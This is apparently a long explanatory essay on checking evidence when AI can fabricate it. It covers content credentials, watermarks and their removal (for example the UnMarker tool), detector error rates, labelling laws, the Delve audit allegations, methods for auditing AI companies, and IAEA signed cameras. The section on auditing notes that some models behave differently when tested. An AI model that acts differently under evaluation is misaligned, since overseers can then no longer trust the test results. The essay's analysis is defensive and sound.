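Elected board members may find this hard to accept, because they also want to know how many voters are angry. Reading for arguments also takes time. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) reports that Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote SB 1159, asked at a hearing how an agency could find three or four real people among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours. Software can group letters that make the same point, but AI can also help people make many different points. In Britain, a service called Objector searches planning applications for possible grounds to object and writes the letters. Its customers are real people with real objections, so an identity check would not reduce the work.

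Some comments contain evidence as well as argument. A homeowner who writes that an electric water heater would require $8,000 of rewiring is making a factual claim that could matter to the decision, but the claim has no value as evidence if the homeowner or the house doesn't exist. Staff can't verify every such claim, but they can ask for an electrician's estimate and check it before they rely on it.

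## Content credentials, watermarks and labelling laws

Contacting senders is slow, so a regulator with 20,000 letters or an editor with a suspicious photograph would rather check the file itself for signs that AI made it. Software can look for content credentials, which are a signed record of the file's history, or for a watermark hidden in the picture, sound or text. If it finds neither, it can only estimate from the content whether AI was involved. China has required AI companies to mark their output since September 2025, and the EU and California have since August 2026. A mark is fairly good evidence that AI made or altered a file, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that it didn't.

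### Signing, editing and checking a file

Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered even one pixel. It puts the hash in a list of statements about the picture, such as when it was taken and the camera model, and signs the list with a secret key. It also attaches a certificate from an outside authority confirming whose key it is. An AI image generator can do the same and include a statement that AI made the picture.

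At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the photograph. This changes the hash, so the camera's list no longer matches the file. If the editing software supports the standard, it writes a new list with the new hash and a note of the changes, includes the camera's list as a record of the earlier version, and signs the result with its own key.

A reader's software then recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and confirms that a recognised authority issued the certificate and has not withdrawn it. If a forger swaps in a different picture, the hashes will not match. He could write a new list to fit his picture, but he would need a recognised signer's private key to sign it.

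A valid credential shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture's message is true. Signing systems can also have flaws. In September 2025, a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III camera could produce a valid signature for an image the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates, which also invalidated honest photographers' credentials.

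A missing credential doesn't prove whether an image or video is real. Many cameras and programs don't write one, a screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms delete such data when they process an upload. A forger can also remove the credential without breaking its signature. In October 2025 the Washington Post tested eight social apps with a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried content credentials (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*). Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to open.

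### How a watermark hides in a picture or a text

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. A simple one can hide in the brightness of pixels. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The watermark's owner uses a secret key to generate a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and adds it to the picture. Viewers won't notice a change of one unit. To test a picture later, the owner computes

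c = (1/N) × Σ xᵢwᵢ

where N is the number of pixels, xᵢ is how far pixel i is above or below the average brightness, and wᵢ is its +1 or −1 in the pattern. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so c is close to 0. In a marked one, each pixel contributes an extra wᵢ × wᵢ = 1, so c is close to 1. If brightness typically varies by about 50 units, chance moves c by only about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05. A result of 1 is 20 times as large as that and can't realistically be a coincidence.

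Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area leaves 250,000 pixels and doubles the typical error to 0.1, which is still small. The bigger problem is that the owner no longer knows which part of the pattern to compare with the remaining pixels. Google's SynthID, introduced in 2023, handles such changes with two neural networks trained together. One adds a mark and the other learns to find it, even after cropping, compression or a change of colours.

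A language model can often choose between several suitable next words, and this choice can be used to watermark text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed using a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. The model then slightly favours green words. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, and chance would produce 140 or more in about one in 100 million texts. In a 20-word text, the same proportion is 14 green words, and chance would produce at least that many about 6% of the time. A short public comment or a single line in a log may therefore be impossible to test. Having another model rewrite the text can also destroy the watermark.

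SynthID's text version uses the secret key to run small tournaments between candidate words. Dathathri and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, compared users' ratings across nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found that the watermark caused no meaningful loss of quality. This supports the experts who rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. Uuk (2026) covered that dispute in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* after Anthropic explained how it would mark text from Claude.

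### How well watermarks survive

In July 2026, a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media. It was plausible because he had gone to hospital in June and had hardly appeared in public since. Fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The watermark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms, which would have removed a content credential. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* adds that OpenAI had begun in May to put both SynthID and C2PA data in its images. Using both is sensible because the credential carries more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive copying.

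Meta's watermark did worse in a test the same month. For *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, Vyas and Davis (2026) made 40 images with Meta's new generator, and Meta's detection tool recognised all of them. When they cropped the images to between a third and a half of their original size, the tool missed 55%. With only 40 images, the true failure rate could be from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can remove the signal, but people routinely crop pictures, often just to fit a screen.

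*UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) presents a tool that removes watermarks by disturbing the frequency patterns in an image, without access to the secret key or the detector. Against watermarks that change an image's structure, which are among the hardest to remove, it cut the best detection rate to 43%. A forger can also run a free generator that adds no watermark.

Watermark detectors can also be wrong. Google's detector classified five images posted by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians denied it. Google updated the tool after Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, investigated. Even a correct result can mislead, because "made or edited" covers both an invented scene and a retouched one. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes a picture of a Scottish National Party press call in which a billboard was brighter than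 in other photographs of the event. The party said that it had edited the picture because sunlight obscured the billboard and that the people in it were "100% real", but did not say whether it had used AI.

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can make a trivial change to it in an AI editor and circulate the copy with its new watermark. *Synthetic Media Policy* (Goodman, Williams and Hendrix, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts who warned that technically skilled people can make authentic images look synthetic. The best defence is an older copy of the photograph without the watermark, but the person accused of faking it may not have one.

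Google launched a public website for checking SynthID watermarks on 7 October 2026. It recognises output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes uploading a fake picture made with Grok. The site found no watermark and reported that a SynthID partner's AI was "unlikely" to have made the picture, but that another company's AI might have. Novak fears that many people will conclude from the missing watermark that the picture is real.

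### What detectors can tell from the content alone

A detector can work on files that neither the forger nor the AI company has marked. It is usually a neural network trained on many real and generated examples, and it scores how closely a new file resembles each group. It learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, so it can fail on a new generator that leaves different ones. Gazis and colleagues call this the field's central open challenge.

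*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on images, audio and video that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well detectors separate real from fake, they scored 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The fakes are now two years old, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's detectors perform, but the same drop could happen whenever generators change.

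Detectors also misclassify real images as AI-generated. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five leading tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The tools made this error on 13.33% of real images overall, and one made it on 40%.

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. Among 100,000 images there are 100 fakes, of which it flags 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 real images. The chance that a flagged image is fake is therefore

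95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

A platform that automatically deleted everything this detector flagged would delete about 53 real images for each fake. With NewsGuard's false alarm rate of 13.33%, the share of flagged images that are fake would fall to about 0.7%. For even half of the flagged images to be fake, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one real image in 1,000.

The same detector is far more useful to a fact-checker who only examines suspicious images. If half of those images are fake, 95% of the ones it flags will be fake. The platform can get closer to the fact-checker's position by using the detector only to choose images for a second check, such as a search for a watermark or a call to the photographer. A second detector may help less than expected, because detectors trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

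Watermark tests largely avoid the problem, because their owners can set a threshold that unmarked content almost never crosses by chance. In the 200-word example, a false alarm rate of one in 100 million would hardly matter even if only one text in 1,000 carried the watermark. Mistakes like the ones Full Fact suspected must then have a cause other than chance, such as a faulty tool or a forgotten edit.

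### Asking a chatbot

Many people check a picture by asking a chatbot about it, which can be worse than using a detector. In 2025, internet users asked Google's AI search mode about a picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker wanted over a corruption scandal, in Portugal. It identified the picture as authentic, according to an AFP story published by NDTV. AFP traced the picture, which had over a million views, to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's own image generator. According to another version of the story, from RNZ (2025), Columbia University's Tow Center tested seven chatbots on ten real news photographs, and all seven failed to identify correctly where the photographs came from.

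The Brennan Center found the same weakness in its tests before the US midterms. It tested again after California's transparency law took effect, and the chatbots Ahmed (2026) describes still failed to spot AI-generated images. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, Ahmed explains that the law requires digital labels in the images, but most chatbots don't check for them. Companies could presumably fix much of this by having chatbots check for credentials and watermarks before answering.

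Gemini already had such a check, but connecting it to a chatbot caused new problems. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a picture the White House had posted, which had been altered to show a woman crying. Gemini's first answer was that the picture contained signs of Google's AI, but a later answer was that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when he uploaded a second file in a conversation, Gemini repeated its result for the first. A real photograph could therefore get the result for a fake, or the reverse. Google soon fixed this bug.

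Chatbots asked to check an image may also add details that no watermark could reveal. Novak used Gemini to make a picture of Donald Trump and Ken Paxton on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot, then uploaded it for checking. Gemini correctly identified the picture as artificial, but added that somebody had inserted the mascot into a real photograph from March 2024. Novak could find no such photograph. A dedicated checker is a better way to look for a watermark because it cannot invent details about the image.

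### Labelling duties in the EU, China and California

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must put machine-readable marks in the generators' output. Organisations and professionals who publish a deepfake must label it, although artistic and satirical works need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith notes that deepfakes made before 2 August don't need labels.

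The EU postponed some of the AI Act's transparency duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, though Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) says most applied on time. The main delay gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, so it is too early to know how many have complied.

*Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) describes the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content as a structured way for companies to comply with the Act. A December 2025 draft called for providers to combine signed metadata with a watermark because no single technique was enough. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026). Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counts only 82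 signatories to the section that commits companies to building a public detector.

The EU's labelling duty does not cover people acting privately. A prankster in France who faked a picture of a damaged bridge would not have to label it, but the company whose tool he used would have to mark it.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, go further because they also cover ordinary users and platforms. AI services must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no hidden label, they describe the content as possibly AI-generated when the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated when they find only other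 traces of AI. A service may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, postponed its start from January to August 2026, and rewrote it two months after it took effect. The law, which does not cover text, requires providers to embed hidden information in generated images, video and audio, including the company's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool that detects this information.

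The rewrite, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that it extends the law to providers with fewer than a million monthly users but no longer makes them offer users a visible label. The hidden label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. If a provider learns that a licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. Providers don't have to look for such changes, so the rule is weak for models that anyone can download, since their makers often don't know who has altered a copy.

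Early compliance was poor. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and ran 243 tests. Seven companies appeared to have no public detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the images from its own generator. Some companies may have complied since, and SB 1000 makes compliance easier by letting them use another company's tool.

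Marks in files do little for the public unless platforms display them. In a 2025 audit, the same publication posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. California's 2025 amendment to the law gave large platforms until January 2027 to show users the provenance data in files, and camera makers until January 2028 to offer it.

### Whether labels change what people believe

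In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Every label they tested made people less likely to believe the claim that came with the image. Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it, while labels that warned of possible deception had a larger effect.

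A label that says only that AI was used can also reduce belief in true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that such labels made nearly 5,000 participants rate headlines as less accurate, whether or not they were true. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. This scepticism is a reasonable response to a label that contains no information about accuracy, but it penalises, for example, a charity that illustrates a correct fact with a generated picture.

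Labels seem to matter even less for arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, which moved their views by about 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who was told who wrote the message believed what they were told, but knowing that it was AI made no significant difference to how persuasive the message was. A photograph is persuasive mainly because people think a camera took it, whereas readers can judge an argument without knowing who made it.

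The biggest worry is fakes that get no label. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) asked people which news headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for false headlines without one, presumably because people assumed somebody had checked the unlabelled headlines.

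These numbers give a rough idea of how many fakes a labelling scheme has to catch. If it labels a share f of them, it reduces total sharing only when

16.1f + 36.2(1 − f) < 29.8

which means that f must be above about 32%. The 30% that Indicator measured would be just short of that. The comparison is loose, because the experiment used fact-checkers' warnings, which are stronger than AI labels, and because unlabelled fakes probably gain less credibility when labels are rare. Still, a scheme that misses most fakes could plausibly do more harm than good, and the fakes it misses will tend to be the ones whose makers tried to avoid it.

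Labelling genuine content may help. In the same experiment, when some true headlines were also labelled as true, participants would have shared only 26.9% of the unlabelled false ones, since a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. Content credentials could have a similar effect for photographs, but only once most genuine photographs have them.

An institution that can set conditions for its evidence doesn't have to wait for that. Goodman and colleagues expect industries such as insurance and finance to adopt provenance first. An insurer can tell customers to photograph damage with an app that signs each picture, and can send an inspector when a picture is unsigned. A missing credential still doesn't prove fraud, but the insurer now has a reason to ask about it. Customers with old phones may wait longer for their money, and the insurer has to pay for the inspections.

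## The Delve allegations and fabricated evidence in audits

Auditors, like insurers, can set conditions for evidence, but most of what they examine is text and screenshots from the company under review. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, an American start-up, of mass-producing security audit reports from a template with the auditor's conclusions already filled in, and of giving clients minutes for meetings that never took place. Delve denies this. The alleged methods barely involve generative AI, which could have made the same kind of deception much harder to spot.

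### What a SOC 2 report is

A business that hands customer data to a cloud service or a payroll company can rarely inspect that supplier itself, so it often asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An independent accountant examines the supplier's safeguards, or controls, such as login checks and backups, and gives an opinion on them. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, publishes the standards, and state law requires a licensed accountant to do the work. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains that a SOC 2 is not a certification and should provide as much assurance as an audit of financial statements. A report can cover any combination of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing, so two genuine reports can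 differ a great deal.

For a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. In both, the supplier describes its own system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor decides what to test, records the results and writes the opinion.

Suppose a supplier promises to close the accounts of employees who leave. The auditor picks some of these employees and compares each one's last day with the date their account closed. The dates may come from a screenshot, a spreadsheet or software connected to the supplier's systems. The software connection is the best source because nobody can edit the data on the way, although the supplier still chooses which systems to connect. For other controls, the auditor reads policies, minutes and training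 records, or simply asks the staff. A month before the allegations, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned that rushed examiners may take the client's word too often.

Dozens of companies, including Delve, sell software that collects this evidence. Some also introduce the customer to an auditor.

### What the leaked reports contained

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and investors soon valued it at $300 million. It promised to make companies compliant in days. In December 2025, somebody emailed hundreds of its clients to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their confidential audit reports. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analyses the leaked files. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of somebody who worked at one of those clients and exchanged information with people at others.

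The leak included 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them contained the same clumsy sentence about software that scans devices. All 259 Type II reports listed the same tests and results, down to the missing word in "because there no security incidents". All 259 also said that the auditor could not test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left.

That last result is close to impossible if auditors really looked. Suppose each company had a 90% chance of keeping every customer for the whole period, which is generous. The chance that all 259 did so would be

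0.9²⁵⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹²

or about one in 700 billion. Somebody must have written the sentence without checking each company's customers.

Some drafts still lacked the client's signature, diagram and description of its business, but they already contained the test results and the auditor's favourable opinion. According to DeepDelver, the template also led to records of events that never happened. Delve's form for board meetings came with the minutes filled in, and the client only had to add details such as the date and the people present. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted minutes for a meeting that it never held. This is among the more believable claims in the post because it embarrasses the person making it, though anonymity lessens the embarrassment.

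Delve also hosted public "trust pages" on which clients listed their safeguards. DeepDelver says these pages showed a full set of green ticks before a client had done any work. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* cites the claim in DeepDelver's post that 321 of 322 such pages showed identical SOC 2 controls.

### What Delve and the auditors say

In an email to clients that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the December warning "AI-generated" and its claims false, but conceded that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. In a video on 3 April 2026, the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve says that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. It attributes the similarities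 to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

A template reasonably explains similar descriptions, and even similar lists of tests, but it can't explain identical results unless the auditors replaced the draft results with their own before signing. DeepDelver compared drafts with signed reports for a few clients and found that only the signature differed. If that holds for most of the 494, Delve's defence fails. Delve or its auditors could answer the charge by choosing 20 clients at random and showing an outside accountant the working papers, which should record who tested what and when. They do not appear to have done so.

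Most of the leaked drafts carried the name or licence number of the audit firm Accorp. According to the consultancy Development Corporate, Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve. That denial is hard to reconcile with a spreadsheet titled "Ongoing Accorp audits", although anyone can type another firm's licence number into a document. Replies from the other audit firms that DeepDelver accuses are hard to find. DeepDelver treats one firm, Prescient Assurance, as a probable victim. Prescient's report on the software company Lovable contained tests specific to that client, but it also relied on the same template minutes.

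Delve admitted the leak, and anyone with the files can check the repetition. The claims that auditors signed without examining anything and that Delve's leaders meant to deceive remain allegations. Some retellings go beyond the evidence. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by a company that sells whistleblowing software, claims that 259 companies had the same keyboard-mashed test data. DeepDelver found such entries only in some rows of the spreadsheet, apparently from staff trying out the report generator.

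The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, and Lovable and other clients said they were moving to competitors. Delve offered customers free new audits and stopped all automation involved in auditors' work, according to *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, an automated summary of its response. Both steps would make sense if Delve were guilty, or if it were innocent but losing customers.

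No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. Delve is a defendant in at least one lawsuit over a March 2026 data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to help train AI models. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, describes the alleged theft of about four terabytes of data through a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source program. Delve had certified the company behind LiteLLM. WeMoral dates the suit against Delve to 21 April, while ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a 1 April suit against Mercor alone. Even if the plaintiffs can show that Delve's audit lacked substance, they will probably struggle to show that a proper one would have prevented the theft.

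IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that Delve's customers may also be liable for flawed reports they relied on. Some of these customers handle American health records, and serious violations of the privacy law covering those records can lead to prison.

The SEC (2024), the American financial markets regulator, found in an order that the accounting firm BF Borgers had fraudulently issued reports on audits that did not meet professional standards. The SEC also said that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the order barred it from auditing companies that file with the SEC.

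### What generative AI adds

Neither case depended on generative AI. One of DeepDelver's main complaints is that Delve advertised AI but delivered forms. DeepDelver also describes the board minutes as boilerplate that no model had written. Templates take little effort to produce, and a customer who reads only the first page won't notice them.

But reports made from a template resemble one another, and the accounting profession's response relies on this. The AICPA has accountants periodically review other firms' work. In May 2026 it told these reviewers that examining one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Where they see warning signs, such as an implausibly short timetable, they may now compare about five engagements and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. This would probably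 have caught the reports in the Delve leak, but it would not catch false reports that a language model had worded differently for each client. Agencies already have this problem with public comments.

Generative AI does appear at one point in DeepDelver's account. When potential customers sent DeepDelver's company security questionnaires, Delve's AI tool answered about 70% of the questions. It drew on the company's inaccurate policies, so its answers described a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) that nobody had carried out. A customer who checked the answers against the policies would have found that they agreed, but this would not have been evidence that the test took place, because the answers were based on the policies.

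Evidence of AI-made documents in finance comes mostly from expense claims. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that AI-made receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents that the software company AppZen detected in September, up from none a year earlier. AppZen sells the detection software and can count only the fakes it catches. A sharp rise is still plausible, because Tan and colleagues found that people are poor at judging receipts by eye.

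False material can also come from the reviewer. In October 2025 the accounting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a review of the Australian government's system for enforcing welfare conditions. An academic had noticed that the report cited papers that did not exist and quoted words that a judge had never written. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that it had used a language model. The errors seem to have been unintentional, and a reader could find them in an afternoon by looking up the references. Neither example shows a company using AI-generated records to pass an outside audit.

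### Tracing records to their source

Whatever wrote a record, an auditor can pick some at random and trace each to a source that the company doesn't control. If a share f of the records is false and the auditor traces n of them, the chance of meeting at least one false record is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the records are false, tracing 22 of them, chosen at random, to an outside source gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 1% are false, reaching the same chance takes about 230. The quality of the forgery makes no difference as long as the outside source is honest.

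If each record takes half an hour to trace, 22 records take 11 hours and 230 take 115. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 alone, but dropped to $6,000 and included a second certification and a penetration test when the customer seemed ready to choose a competitor. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, $6,000 pays for only 30 hours of work on all three. An auditor in a country with lower wages could do more for the money, but a buyer offered a price this low should ask how many records anyone will trace.

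Who chooses the records matters as much as how many there are. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that an auditor's independence is at risk if the software vendor sets the deadline, controls the fee or restricts access to evidence. An auditor that gets most of its work from one vendor also has a reason to keep that vendor happy.

### Evidence in an audit of an AI company

There is no publicly known case of synthetic media defeating an AI safety audit. The Delve affair is not an example, even though several of Delve's clients sell AI products, because a SOC 2 report covers data protection, not whether a model is dangerous. But a safety auditor still has to rely on many of the same kinds of records.

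Written policies are the easiest evidence to produce, and a genuine policy can still describe something the company doesn't do. For instance, DeepDelver's company had a policy saying that it managed laptops centrally, but employees sent in screenshots of their settings instead. If an AI company's policy requires a test for dangerous capabilities before each release, the auditor can pick a past release from public announcements and ask for records of the test that preceded it or, better still, attend the next test.

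An auditor can check a safety committee's minutes by looking for the effects that its decisions should have had. If the committee decided to delay a launch, customers or suppliers will have heard about the delay. The auditor can also speak to two of the people listed as present, separately and without notice, and ask what they disagreed about. An outside board member is the best choice because managers have less influence over what that person says. Two half-hour conversations per meeting are practical for the handful of meetings that matter most. People forget details, so small differences between their accounts prove little.

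In a remote interview, the person on screen may be a deepfake of someone else, as happened to Senator Cardin. Meeting in person removes most of that risk for the cost of a flight and a hotel room. The auditor should choose whom to meet from a full staff list, since a real employee whom the company has picked and coached may be as misleading as a fake one. Former employees are useful because they no longer depend on the company, though some have a grudge and others have signed agreements not to talk.

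An auditor can check a transcript of a safety test by running the test again. The model's words will vary, so the auditor should compare rates. Suppose a company reports that its model gave harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 requests, or 2%. The auditor repeats 100 of those requests, chosen at random, and expects about two harmful answers. If ten answers are harmful, the reported rate is almost certainly wrong for the model being tested, because chance would produce ten or more only about once in 30,000 attempts. The auditor should also add new requests, in case the company has trained the model on the old ones. This assumes that the auditor is testing the model the public gets, which attested tests on sealed hardware are meant to confirm. It also assumes that the model behaves normally during a test, but Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that some models behave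 differently when they are being tested.

Logs are too long to read in full, but an auditor can check one by sending the system 20 requests over several weeks and noting the time of each. All 20 should appear in the log that the company later hands over. This takes an hour or two and shows whether the log is complete for ordinary traffic, but not whether staff recorded their own unusual activity. For that, the auditor needs records that somebody else holds, such as the cloud provider's account of which machines ran and for how long. A company can also send an outside body a hash of its log every day, which would reveal any later change to an entry but not an entry that was false when written.

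Auditors and companies increasingly use language models to summarise thousands of transcripts. A summary only counts as evidence once somebody has compared it with the originals. An auditor can do this by reading 50 random transcripts and writing down what they contain before opening the summary, since readers who see the summary first tend to find what it describes. Each important claim should also link to the transcript that supports it, which would have exposed the false references in Deloitte's review. Links don't reveal omissions, though. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a serious failure that the summary leaves out, a random sample of 50 would include such a transcript only about 5% of the time, so the auditor also has to search the originals for the failures that would matter most.

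A small audit team can't do all of this for every record. It should start with the claims that would change the decision if they were false. It should also state in its report which records it took on trust, because unchecked records limit the assurance it can honestly claim.

### False leaks about a sound audit

Someone may also forge evidence to make a good audit look corrupt. A competitor or a hostile government could circulate a fake email in which an auditor agrees to ignore a dangerous test result, perhaps on the day before a release. Delve's founders say something similar happened to them, and describe the posts as a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Calling the first email AI-generated did not rebut its accusations, because a person can use AI to write a true accusation.

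The Delve files are unusually easy to authenticate. Every client received its own draft, so a journalist can ask a dozen clients to compare their copies with the leaked ones. If a fifth of the leaked reports were forgeries, a random dozen would include at least one about 93% of the time. Sampling would probably miss a single altered page in an otherwise genuine leak, so the journalist should start with the page that contains the accusation and ask its supposed author and recipients about it.

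An auditor can prepare for this by depositing a hash of the final report and the main working papers with an outside body on the day of signing, which takes a few minutes. If a different version of the report later appears, anyone with the original can show which version matches the hash. This does not help against an invented email, which has no original, and the auditor can't use the archive to prove that no such email exists.

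Confidentiality makes false leaks harder to refute. Only specified readers may see a SOC 2 report, and a safety audit may contain details that would help people misuse the model, so the auditor often can't publish the original to expose a fake. The auditor and the company can agree in advance on a third party who may read the disputed document and announce whether it is genuine. The third party needs to be available at short notice, in case the leak appears just before a release.

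## Signed surveillance cameras at nuclear sites

A safety auditor who gets records from the company under review has to compare them with records from another source. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, avoids much of this work by making its own records. It leaves cameras running in reactor halls and fuel stores between inspectors' visits. The site operator still controls the building, the lights and the mains power, and may work for the government the agency is checking.

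The IAEA had over 1,400 such cameras by 2016, according to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016). They take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. Stills use less battery power than film and are easier to review. In its 2011 equipment handbook, the IAEA requires at least two pictures of any object being moved, so that inspectors can tell which way it went. If it takes at least 20 minutes to move a fuel container out of view, the camera needs to take a picture at least every ten.

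### One picture from the lens to the inspector

In a surveillance camera above a spent fuel pond, the image sensor and processor share a sealed module. Before a picture leaves the module, the processor signs it with the camera's own secret key and then encrypts it, as Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) explains. The International Atomic Energy Agency certifies the camera's key itself, whereas a consumer camera that signs photographs relies on an outside company to certify its key.

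The camera stores the picture on a memory card, and equipment in a tamper-indicating cabinet makes further copies. Both have backup batteries. An inspector collects the data on the next visit, or the system sends it to the agency over a secure connection. Software decrypts the picture, checks its signature and scans it for movement. An inspector then compares what happened at the pond with what the operator reported.

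An operator who removed fuel at 02:10 might generate a picture of an undisturbed pond and insert it into the cabinet's storage or the connection to the agency. The picture would fail the signature check, however realistic it looked, because he doesn't have the camera's key. He might instead try a replay attack, reusing the genuine picture from 02:00, which has a valid signature. The agency would notice this during review because it would have two copies of the 02:00 picture and none from 02:10. Deleting the 02:10 picture would also leave a gap, which would give inspectors a reason to check the fuel again.

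The key is difficult to steal because the camera's housing destroys its keys if somebody breaks in. The agency's electronic seals work similarly. One widely used type closes a container with a loop of optical fibre and sends a pulse of light around it about every eighth of a second. The seal records every opening, and fine wires inside its case detect drilling. If somebody opens the case, the seal erases its keys. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years keeps this protection working.

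### Reducing the attack surface

The camera is hard to attack partly because it does so little. It takes pictures, signs and encrypts them, stores them and reports faults. It doesn't need to open documents or accept pictures from the operator, so the operator can't send it a malicious file disguised as evidence. Giving it commands requires both a certificate and a password. All the sensitive parts are inside the sealed module, so the agency can let other people replace parts outside it.

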